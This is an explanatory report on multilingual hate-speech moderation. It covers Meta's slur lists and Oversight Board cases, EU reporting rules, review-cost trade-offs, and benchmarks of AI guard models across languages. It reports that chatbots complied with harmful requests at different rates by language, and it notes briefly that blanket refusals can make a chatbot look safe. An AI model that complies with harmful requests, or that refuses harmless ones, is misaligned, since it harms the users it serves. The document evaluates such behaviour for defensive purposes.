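The 22 configurations include all 16 from xAI's Grok family, all four from DeepSeek and two of five from Anthropic's Claude family. Most models appear in four configurations, so the 22 represent only a handful of separate models. Grok's configurations gave unsafe responses to an average of 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, in line with earlier research.

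Chatbots might seem safer in Bengali because they misunderstand the request, but Grok did so in only 2.2% of cases, too few to explain the difference. Mistranslations could also make some requests harmless, but translation quality was only weakly related to safety. In a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations were again most vulnerable in English, although these included fewer Grok models and more GPT ones.

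This is good evidence that chatbots don't always become less safe as a language's resources decrease. But it concerns whether chatbots comply with harmful requests, not whether a filter recognises abuse in someone's post. A chatbot that refuses to explain theft in Bengali may still fail to recognise a Bengali insult. The 22.0% and 12.3% also count only unsafe responses, so a chatbot that refused every Bengali request, even harmless ones, would appear perfectly safe in Bengali.

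In Sabadin and colleagues' comparison, the toxicity classifier had its lowest AUC in English. The English test was probably harder, though, because it was the only one whose harmless sentences included reclaimed slurs and innocent words that look like slurs.

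## Slur lists and enforcement on large platforms

Benchmarks test a filter by itself, but on a large platform, what happens to a post also depends on which words the company bans, which posts its software searches and who checks the matches. Most of the public evidence concerns Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, because the Oversight Board publishes its decisions on Meta's moderation and Meta replies in public.

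### How a word gets onto Meta's lists

Meta keeps a separate slur list for each "market", a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes the procedure:

1. A regional team studies what a word means locally and how common it is on Meta's platforms. The team collects at least 50 posts containing the word, along with background such as news articles and academic research.
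2. Policy staff review this material under Meta's rules.
3. If the word goes on the list, moderators get guidance on permitted uses. People may use a slur about themselves, report on it, condemn it or mean something else by it.
4. Once a year, operations staff and regional teams check whether each listed word is still offensive.

Fifty posts are enough to show that people use a word as an insult, but they give only a rough idea of how often it is harmless. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen posts were harmless, the true share could be from about 11% to 33%. Meta's account doesn't specify how many harmless uses would keep a word off the list.

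Posts are assigned to moderators mainly by language and partly by country. Spanish posts from Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and Uruguay share a queue, while a French post from Argentina goes to a queue for French. If a post contains a slur from another language, software highlights it for the moderator. When the context is unclear, moderators tend to remove the post.

Meta published this account after the Oversight Board recommended it in its decision *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). The Board also complained that Meta's earlier explanations were confusing. Meta had said that its ban on slurs was global but that each word was a slur only in certain markets, which left it unclear whether Meta could remove a post in one country for using a word listed in another.

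The lists remain secret. SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, says civil society groups have asked for years to see the terms that Meta bans outright. Publishing the lists would make evasion easier, but while they are secret, users can't know in advance which words are forbidden, and outsiders can't point out bad entries.

Meta can set its software either to send posts that match its slur list to a moderator or to delete them automatically. It may also give the user a strike for a deleted post, and it can restrict the account after several strikes. The user can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, which hears only a few cases.

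### "Kalar" in Myanmar

The Burmese word "kalar" has harmless origins and forms part of everyday words such as "kalar pae" (chickpea) and "kalar htine" (chair), but Buddhist nationalists also use it as a slur against Muslims. Allan (2017), a Facebook vice-president, explained in *Hard Questions* that the company had decided to remove the word only when it was used to attack a person or group.

In practice, Facebook removed much more. Dozens of users reported temporary bans in May 2017, according to Frontier Myanmar's *Facebook ‘ban’ of anti-Muslim slur sparks outcry*, and some said Facebook had blocked them for other words containing the same sound. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) recounts that Facebook deleted a post in which the writer Aung Kaung Myat told his friends that "kalar" was banned, and barred him from posting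 for 24 hours.

Allan admitted that Facebook had had trouble enforcing the policy, mainly because context was hard to understand, and wrote that it had since got it right. Difficulty with context explains the mistake about Aung Kaung Myat's post, but it wouldn't explain removing posts for a word like "chickpea", which is clearly not an insult even without context. If users lost posts over such words, Facebook more likely matched the slur inside longer words, since Burmese, like Thai, doesn't reliably put spaces between words.

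In 2021, after the military coup in Myanmar, Facebook removed a Burmese post containing "ta-yote", a word for both China and Chinese people. According to the Oversight Board, the company argued that the writer hadn't made clear that the insult was aimed at the country or its government. The Board overturned the removal. Presuming that an ambiguous word refers to people protects a minority from abuse, but it also restricts criticism of a powerful neighbouring state.

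### "Shaheed" and the rules on terrorism

Meta restricted the Arabic word "shaheed" not through a slur list but under its rules on dangerous organisations and individuals, which cover groups such as Hamas. The word is often translated as "martyr", and Meta presumed that meaning, so it treated the word as praise whenever a post applied it to someone the company had designated as dangerous, even in a news report. Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta’s most-moderated word* describes this as a blanket ban based on one of the word's several meanings.

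Meta's internal attempts to revise the rule stalled, and in February 2023 it asked the Board for advice. The Board was about to publish its opinion when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. It waited to see whether the war would change its reasoning, then decided that its original view held up, according to Axios' *Meta's broad-brush ban on Islamic term harmed free speech, board rules* (2024). Meta had acknowledged that the rule might wrongly remove "swathes of content".

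In March 2024 the Oversight Board called the ban unnecessary and disproportionate. It recommended removing a post that calls a designated person "shaheed" only if the post breaks another rule or contains at least one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or a call to do so
- a reference to an event that Meta has designated, such as a terrorist attack

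Even then, news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation should stay up.

The Oversight Board accepted that extremists sometimes use the word to glorify people who died committing terrorism. *Shaheed*, by CyberWell, an organisation that monitors online antisemitism, criticises the change for allowing prohibited content to stay online. This concern is valid, since a post that praises an attacker with only this word and an ordinary portrait might now stay up. The three signals are also hard to detect, because a filter would have to recognise weapons in pictures and references to particular attacks.

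By the end of 2025, 21 months after the Board's opinion, Meta had changed its instructions to moderators but not its public rules. Arabic speakers therefore still couldn't find out from those rules how Meta treated one of the words it removed most often.

### "Tugeges" in Kenya

A word can stay on a slur list after it stops being a slur. "Tugeges" is the plural of a Kikuyu word for someone so confused that they stare blankly. During Kenya's 2022 election, people used it for Kikuyu voters who they thought had voted without considering the consequences. Meta added it to its slur list for Swahili markets in January 2024 and defined it as "retarded Kikuyu".

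The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* describes Meta's removal of a Facebook comment. Before an African Union election in February 2025, a Kenyan politician endorsed a candidate, and a Facebook user dismissed the statement as meant for "tugeges", the politician's own supporters. Meta's software deleted the comment without human review and gave the user a strike. The user appealed, and a moderator upheld the deletion.

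In June 2025 the Board asked Meta why the word was on the list. Meta investigated, found that people now also used it to criticise politicians, and took it off the list in July. It restored the comment on 23 July, five months after the user posted it. In December the Board ruled that the word had not been a slur when the comment appeared, and arguably had not been one when Meta listed it.

The appeal failed because the moderator applied the same list as the software. Human review can correct a filter's mistakes in applying the list to a post, but not a bad entry in the list, because moderators have to follow it too.

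Meta had reasons for caution. Hate speech had helped fuel violence that killed about 1,200 people after an earlier Kenyan election. In June 2024 Kenya's social cohesion agency called the word hurtful and dehumanising, but didn't treat it as hate speech. The Board accepted Meta's decision to search for slurs automatically well before the 2027 election, but warned that such searches can remove legitimate speech.

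The Board also recommended letting users correct a post themselves. Meta replied in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) that it already lets people erase a first strike by completing a short lesson on its rules. More than 80% of those who started the lesson finished it. The lesson helps people who broke a rule by accident, but someone in the Kenyan user's position would be studying a rule they hadn't broken, and completing it wouldn't restore the comment.

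### "Murzyn" in Poland

In Poland the dispute was about "murzyn", a word Meta had left off its slur list. Before the European elections of June 2024, the far-right alliance Confederation posted a picture of a Black man behind the prime minister, with a caption calling the man a "murzyn". The post got about 170,000 views and ten users reported it, but Meta left it up.

Meta had considered listing the word in 2023 but decided against it, according to the Oversight Board's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), because the word was historically neutral and resembled other words, which could lead to wrongful removals. Meta didn't name those other words, but one possible example is Murzynowo, the name of several Polish villages.

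Most Board members considered the word a slur. They noted that the main Polish dictionaries now mark it as offensive and that the Polish Language Council advised against its public use in 2020. A minority wanted clearer evidence that the word itself creates an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation, as Meta's definition requires. The Board recommended adding it to the Polish list.

Meta instead classified "murzyn" as a proxy term, a word that stands for a protected group. Moderators now remove posts that attack people referred to by this word, but the word alone doesn't break the rules. The difference matters for posts like Confederation's, which the Board's majority thought Meta's rules would have allowed without the slur.

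### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Finding out whether a platform treats one language worse than another requires comparing many cases. A review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR and published in 2022 compared enforcement in Arabic and Hebrew during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content per user in Arabic and missed more violations in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

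Meta responded by developing a Hebrew classifier, which should help it find more abuse in Hebrew but does not address the removal of Arabic speakers' harmless posts.

In *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, Nicholas and Bhatia describe a classifier trained on too few examples of one Arabic dialect. It misread words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the platform removed posts by LGBTQ people on a large scale. They also give the example of the Basque word "uso", which means "dove" but is often used as a homophobic insult. A model that has learned from English to associate doves with peace may miss the insult.

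The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, has since studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. It relied largely on surveys and interviews. These can reveal problems, such as moderators receiving posts in dialects they don't know, but can't establish error rates.

### Abuse that stayed up in Myanmar and Ethiopia

While Facebook was deleting harmless uses of "kalar", it was missing much of the hate speech in Burmese. Facebook reported that its software found only 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, the year of the military's atrocities against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. BSR's 2018 assessment concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

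Amnesty International reached a similar conclusion about the war in northern Ethiopia. Its 2023 report, as summarised by Sabadin and colleagues, found that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans. It also found that Meta's algorithms spread those posts further, so a better filter would have solved only part of the problem.

Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) suggests that enforcement in Myanmar is still patchy. Researchers found 232 Facebook posts between August 2025 and July 2026 that they judged serious enough to restrict under international law. They watched each post for a month, then reported those that were still up and appealed when Facebook rejected a report.

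More than half of the posts disappeared before the researchers reported them. Reports and appeals led to the removal of few of the others, and over a third of the full set stayed online. The researchers couldn't tell whether software, a moderator or the person who posted it had deleted a post. They had also chosen the posts through searches and referrals, so these proportions don't represent all hate speech in Myanmar.

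Most of the posts dehumanised a group, accused it collectively of crimes or spread invented stories about it, without openly calling for violence. Even a longer slur list would miss many of them.

### What platforms must publish in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there to report on their moderation twice a year. They must give the number of moderators for each official EU language, describe the moderators' qualifications and report the accuracy of automated moderation by language. Arabic, Turkish and Burmese are not official EU languages, so the law doesn't require figures for them, even though many people in Europe write in Arabic or Turkish.

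The law also requires platforms to tell users when they hide a post or reduce its visibility. Users can't appeal if they don't know this has happened. In 2022, German journalists found that TikTok comments containing certain words, including "gay" and "Auschwitz", were visible only to the people who had written them.

Accuracy figures are hard to compare even when platforms publish them. TikTok's precision of 97.6% in the second half of 2025, for example, covers many kinds of violation, so precision for hate speech in a small language could still be poor. Staff numbers are ambiguous too, since platforms may count a moderator who reads three languages once or three times.

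How a platform finds errors can matter even more. Suppose it counts a removal as wrong only if the user appeals successfully. The table shows an invented example in which the software is equally accurate in two languages and only people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal.

| | Larger language | Smaller language |
|---|---|---|
| Automated removals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong removals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
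| Appeals | 400 | 100 |
| Successful appeals | 320 | 50 |
| Error rate based on appeals | 3.2% | 0.5% |

In both languages, 10% of removals are wrong, but the software seems six times more accurate in the smaller language because its speakers appeal less often and moderators reject half of their justified appeals.

Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, propose comparing the success rates of appeals across languages. In the example, the rates are 80% and 50%, a difference that would reveal the weaker review in the smaller language. But they point out that the comparison can mislead if speakers of one language are less aware that they can appeal. A better check is to have native speakers review a random sample of removed and remaining posts in each language.

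The Oversight Board has asked Meta to publish its internal accuracy audits in a form that allows such comparisons. At the end of 2025, Meta reported that it had launched the first version of a new system for measuring accuracy and would share data with the Board as the system matured.

### Less automatic detection since January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would rely less on automation to find hate speech and more on reports from users. Its classifiers can still delete posts without human review. It also continues to search for hate speech automatically in countries in crisis, and did so in Kenya without formally declaring a crisis there. Its use of automation therefore now depends on the country as well as the language.

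The change should reduce wrongful removals, because software that searches fewer posts makes fewer false matches. But it relies more on user reports, which the Myanmar test suggests may achieve little. Human Rights Myanmar also notes that automatic detection fell sharply after the announcement, according to Facebook's own figures. Its test began after the change, however, so it can't show whether more hate speech stayed up than before.

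Wrongful removals also continue. The Oversight Board reports that between April and November 2025, people in Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India posted slurs in a positive or self-referential way, and Meta deleted their posts. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* describes the Indian post, a video about the 19th-century revolutionary Udaiya Chamar that repeatedly used "chamar", a caste name that is also a slur against Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Meta restored all five posts after the Board asked about them.

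Meta may again automate more of its enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announces that the company has begun deploying more advanced AI systems, which it expects to enforce its rules more accurately. Such systems could distinguish a video about Udaiya Chamar from an insult more reliably than a word match. However, they would still have deleted the Kenyan comment if their instructions had listed "tugeges" as a slur.

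## Choices for services that operate in many languages

A newspaper or a small games company can't research every slur as Meta does, but it faces many of the same choices. It has to decide what happens to a flagged post, whether one policy and one model are enough for every country, and who updates the word lists.

### Remove, review or leave up

The best action for a flagged post depends on the filter's precision in that language (p) and on three costs that the service has to judge for itself. They are the damage from a harmful post that stays up (H), the damage from removing a harmless one (W), and the cost of a review, including the delay (C). If moderators always decide correctly, the expected costs per flagged post are:

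- leave it up: p × H
- remove it automatically: (1 − p) × W
- send it to a moderator: C

A service can remove a flagged post, leave it up or send it to a moderator, and it should choose the option with the least expected harm and expense. If removing a harmless post does as much damage as leaving up a toxic one, and precision is 95%, a review is worthwhile only if it costs less than 5% of that damage. At a precision of 50%, a review is worthwhile if it costs up to half of that damage. Moderators who can't read the language will make mistakes of their own, which makes review less valuable.

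Many services leave up posts that score below one threshold, act automatically on posts that score above a second, higher threshold, and have moderators check the rest. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested what happens when a service sets these thresholds on English text and then uses them for other text. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on English hate speech and picked thresholds that kept both kinds of error low on 738 English examples. The table shows results for 3,017 English texts and for versions of them in Tamil and in mixed Tamil and English.

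| Version | Hateful texts allowed | Harmless texts flagged automatically | All texts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Tamil-English | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

The model allowed fewer hateful texts in Tamil mainly because its confidence was low on most texts, which it sent to review. A service without Tamil-speaking moderators would have nobody to review nearly two-thirds of the texts.

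The team also tried sending a mixed text to review whenever the model treated it differently from its English version. This cut the share of harmless texts flagged from 10.4% to 4.6% but raised the share sent to review to 35.5%. A real service would need to translate each post to get an English version. Software generated the Tamil and mixed texts, so results may differ for posts written by people.

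Review on this scale is expensive but may be affordable. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of users' exposure to German hate speech on Twitter would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under German law at the time.

### One guard model in three languages

Suppose a forum uses the large Qwen3Guard model in English, Arabic and romanised Hindi, and receives 100,000 posts in each language. In each language, 300 posts contain implicit hate and 2,000 are harmless but resemble hate, for example because they quote an insult to condemn it. Sabadin and colleagues measured the model's error rates on deliberately difficult sentences, so this example applies those rates only to these 2,300 posts and assumes that the model correctly passes the other 97,700. The numbers of posts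 are invented.

| | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on difficult posts | 26.2% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| Miss rate | 8.6% | 63.4% | 77.1% |
| Hateful posts flagged | 274 | 110 | 69 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 524 | 574 | 398 |
| Precision | 34% | 16% | 15% |
| Justified action | Review flagged posts | Review only until a better tool is available | None based on this guard alone |

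Automatic removal would be hard to justify in any of the three languages. Even in English, it would delete 1.9 harmless posts for each hateful one, so the forum would have to consider a hateful post almost twice as damaging as a wrongful removal. Having moderators review the flagged posts makes more sense, because they would find 274 of the 300 hateful posts by reading 798. The guard ranks English posts fairly well, with an AUC of 0.84, so the forum might find a higher threshold at which automatic removal is accurate enough.

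In Arabic, moderators would read 684 flagged posts and find 110 hateful ones. If they picked 684 of the 2,300 difficult posts at random, they would find about 89, so the guard adds little. With PolyGuard, they would find 252 but have to read 1,632 posts. The forum needs Arabic-speaking moderators and user reports as well as the guard until it finds a better model.

Among difficult posts in romanised Hindi, the guard finds 69 hateful ones, barely more than the 61 that a random choice would find. Its AUC is 0.54, so changing the threshold won't help much. The forum could still use the guard for open threats and slurs if a separate test showed that it detects them, but shouldn't treat an unflagged post as safe.

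Mukherjee and Mathew suggest tracking such gaps with an equalised odds ratio, which compares a language with English:

ratio = the lower of (smaller detection rate / larger detection rate) and (smaller false-positive rate / larger false-positive rate)

A ratio of 1 means equal error rates. Here it is 0.40 for Arabic and 0.25 for romanised Hindi. A guard that was equally bad in every language would also score 1, so the forum can't use the ratio to decide what to do with a flagged post.

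### Where automatic removal should wait

For poorly served languages, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to moderators who speak the language instead of acting on them automatically. A stricter rule would allow automatic removal only in languages where native speakers have validated the filter. Its main advantage is that it prevents a faulty filter from silencing a whole language community before anyone notices.

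Checking precision takes little work. If native speakers review 100 randomly chosen flagged posts and find 95 that break the rules, the true precision is probably between 89% and 98%. Missed harm is much harder to measure. In the forum example, 1,000 unflagged posts would contain no more than about three hateful ones, so reviewers would have to read many thousands to estimate the miss rate reliably. A service can therefore use a small sample of flagged posts to justify automatic removal, but not to claim that it protects its users.

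The strongest objection to this rule is that doing nothing can be worse. Hate speech that stayed up did serious damage in Myanmar and Ethiopia, and a service with no local moderators would leave more of it up under this rule. Milder automatic measures could help while a post waits for review, such as asking the writer to reconsider or limiting how widely others can share the post. The service should tell the writer about any limit, so that the writer can appeal.

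### Policies and word lists

A single global policy is easier to explain to users and apply consistently. National policies can follow local law and usage, but they can also give governments a way to silence critics. They are also harder to apply to languages spoken in several countries, since people in Spain and Colombia may read the same Spanish post.

A service could write one rule for everyone, such as a ban on attacking people for their religion, and have local staff supply the words and examples for each country. It would then need separate national rules only where the law requires them.

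Local staff are also best placed to maintain word lists, but they need a reason to revisit old entries. The Kenyan word "tugeges" stayed on Meta's slur list for 18 months, although Meta's procedure includes a yearly check. A service could record who added each word, for which country and with what meaning. It could also have native speakers regularly review a sample of each word's recent matches. If many matches are harmless, the word should no longer trigger automatic removal.

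Few services can afford this in every language. Mukherjee and Mathew, who both work for online platforms, argue against simply spending the most on the largest languages. They propose ranking communities by risk:

R = f(vulnerability, service impact)

Vulnerability covers conflict, social instability and a high share of young users. Service impact covers how much people rely on the platform and how badly its AI works for them. These factors could put Tigrinya ahead of a much larger language in a peaceful country. However, Mukherjee and Mathew don't define f, so two companies could rank the same languages differently.

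### LionGuard 2 in Singapore

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that Singapore's government technology agency built for local use. It covers English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, less reliably, Tamil. Government services can use it to check chatbot prompts and replies.

The training set has only 26,207 texts, compared with PolyGuard's 1.91 million. It includes 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums and another 2,098 local comments that a language model rewrote as chatbot prompts. The rest come from English datasets. Three language models labelled the texts. The team chose them from six candidates because their labels agreed best with those of six human annotators.

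LionGuard 2 uses a large OpenAI model to turn each text into 3,072 numbers, which a small classifier uses to rate the text. Only the small classifier needs training, which takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre chip. The fine-tuned model scored slightly lower than the small classifier on the team's own test and slightly higher in Singlish.

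The table shows F1 scores on RabakBench, the Singaporean benchmark.

| System | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.70 | Not supported |
| Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

LionGuard 2 also did best in Chinese and Malay, with scores of 0.88 and 0.78, although two of the paper's tables match the scores to the languages differently. Google's service and Llama Guard 4 did better in Tamil. On four general English benchmarks, LionGuard 2 ranked first on two and scored well below Llama Guard 3 on another.

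The comparison favours LionGuard 2 because its developers helped create RabakBench, and both use the same categories of harm. They also ran every system at a threshold of 0.5, whereas a customer could adjust the threshold of a commercial tool. But the lead of 0.18 in Singlish is still too large to dismiss.

The dependence on OpenAI's model is a weakness. If OpenAI changes or withdraws it, the agency will have to retrain and retest the classifier.

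### BabelSafe and BabelGuard

LionGuard 2 has fixed categories of harm, so a new rule would require new labels. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BabelGuard, a guard model that can judge texts against written rules from different countries. BabelGuard was trained on part of the paper's benchmark, BabelSafe.

To build the benchmark, the team collected 17 official documents on AI and had GPT-5 extract rules from each article in its original language. The documents cover 13 language settings, with French and Canadian French counted separately. Language models then wrote requests that break each rule and similar requests that don't. They also rewrote both kinds as professional or bureaucratic enquiries with local details. Five language models labelled the results, and the team kept only texts on which at least four agreed. When people checked these labels, 81.6% of their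 individual judgements matched.

The larger BabelGuard model has 7 billion parameters. It takes a text and a set of rules, then outputs whether the text is safe, which rules it breaks and why. A smaller version only labels texts safe or unsafe. The table compares both with four of the eleven other guard models in the study. The first three columns of figures are F1 scores on BabelSafe, and the last is the average F1 score on six existing multilingual benchmarks.

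| Model | Direct requests | Disguised requests | Chatbot replies | Harmless disguised requests flagged | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard, large | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 19% | 0.82 |
| BabelGuard, small | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 5% | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, open) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0% | 0.71 |
| PolyGuard | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 2% | 0.77 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0% | 0.69 |
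| OpenAI Moderation | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.57 |

The large BabelGuard had the highest F1 scores, but it flagged 19% of the harmless disguised requests and missed half of the unsafe replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which also accepts written rules, flagged almost none of those harmless requests, so it might suit a service mainly concerned about over-blocking. But it took about 13 seconds per text on the team's hardware, compared with 1.5 for the large BabelGuard.

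The other guards' low scores don't show that they are bad at detecting abuse. Many BabelSafe rules concern duties in AI law, such as human oversight of a risky system, and those guards were not built to enforce such duties. Only the large BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard received the rules during the test, and BabelGuard was also trained on texts written from the same rules and templates. Its lead on the other benchmarks is smaller, and part of that lead probably comes from extra training data that shares a source with some of the tests. Without that data, its average fell to 0.79, close to PolyGuard's.

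A service can enforce a new national rule more accurately by giving the model the rule's text, even if the model wasn't trained on that rule, though training on it helps more. In another experiment, the team left 10% of the rules out of training and then tested the model on them. Its average F1 score was 0.61 without the text of the relevant rule and 0.75 with it.

BabelGuard's scores varied little between languages, with F1 ranging from 0.88 to 0.93 on disguised requests. But language models wrote the test in standard forms of languages with plenty of digital text, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle Arabic dialects or romanised Hindi. A service would also need rules about hate speech and harassment, which mostly come from other laws, and would have to keep its rules current. BabelSafe's English rules, for example, come partly from a US executive order that President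 Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Local data or stronger general models

LionGuard 2 offers evidence for training on local data. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 score of 0.80, while training on public English datasets alone gave 0.45. Adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the Singlish data lowered the Tamil score from 0.51 to 0.23, apparently because the translation dropped or mistranslated the insults. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a similar result from CultureGuard, a project in nine languages. Its guard, trained on culturally adapted data that native speakers had checked, beat guards trained on translated English.

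The main objection is the cost of collecting and labeling data in each language and updating it as slang changes. A service may not be able to afford this for a language that few of its users speak. A general model covers many languages at once, and its next version may be better in all of them. Translation into English also works well in some languages, including Amharic, though Lemofouet and colleagues' claim that it is better for most low-resource languages goes beyond the evidence.

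But a better model doesn't always help with the languages where one is most needed, as Sabadin and colleagues found with Arabic and romanised Hindi. The larger guard models they compared have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, though, and today's leading general models may do better.

LionGuard 2 also shows how much the usefulness of local data depends on a strong general model. When Tan and colleagues replaced OpenAI's model with five others, the best scored 0.64 in Singlish, compared with 0.88 for OpenAI's. For many services, the most practical combination is probably a strong general model and a small set of local examples, which they need for testing even if they never train on them.

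### Judging messages by what they do

Sabadin and colleagues argue that filters should look for harmful acts rather than particular words, because acts such as asking a child for secrecy, demanding money or isolating someone from friends occur in every language, while the words vary. Their example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which may be part of grooming if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old, but may be about a surprise present if it comes from an older sibling. A filter given only the message can't distinguish these cases.

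This approach suits detecting grooming and scams, where each message may look harmless on its own. It is less clear that it works for hate speech, because a service may be unable to find out who is using a slur about whom. A model still has to understand the language to recognise what a message does.

Sabadin and colleagues predict that a filter built this way would separate harmful from harmless messages about as well as native speakers can, with smaller differences between languages. Nobody has tested this, because there are no suitable multilingual test sets for grooming, coercion or scams. The research behind the idea mostly uses English chats between offenders and adults posing as children.

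To judge whether a request for secrecy is suspicious, a system has to analyse the conversation and the relationship between the people in it, which exposes more ordinary private speech. A service could limit this by analysing conversations only where the risk is high, such as when unknown adults message children, but it would then miss harm elsewhere.

### Replacing Perspective API

Services that use Perspective have until 31 December 2026 to switch. According to Perspective's sunset notice, Jigsaw planned to handle requests for access and higher usage limits only until February. The forum software company Discourse advises its customers to move to its own plugin, which uses general language models to sort posts.

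Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor that researchers could rely on. The first five are technical and the others concern governance.

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Fixed, citable versions of the model, data and measures |
| Validity | A clear definition of what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
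| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate validation and published results for each language |
| Independence | Open-source software, free of any vendor and of the systems it evaluates |
| Transparency | Model, training data and labelling rules open to outside audit |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity developed with affected communities, with disagreements on record |
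| Accountability | Continuous independent audits, with published findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Funding from several institutions, so that the tool survives if one withdraws |

They conclude that no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and uses its loose definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and according to its documentation, it scores swearing as toxic regardless of tone. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, a similar model from Google, let the operator write the definition in a prompt, but people rarely keep track of different versions of these prompts.

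An operator can partly fix that last problem by saving a copy of an open guard model and the exact wording of its policy. Hartmann and colleagues similarly advise, for now, using open models with clear versions and publishing the prompts and settings. The operator would still have to validate the guard in each language.

Some of the requirements conflict with privacy. Information about speakers and their conversations makes reclaimed slurs easier to recognise, but it means storing more personal data about vulnerable people. Publishing details about annotators also reduces their privacy. Funding is another obstacle, because research grants usually end long before a tool stops needing maintenance. Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what a successor would cost. They propose a permanent working group of academic associations and point to Dynabench, a testing platform that Meta transferred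 to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it.

While Perspective still works, a service that uses it should run the tool that will replace it on the same posts and have native speakers label a sample in each language. It should then use the error rates on those samples to choose new thresholds rather than copy the old ones.
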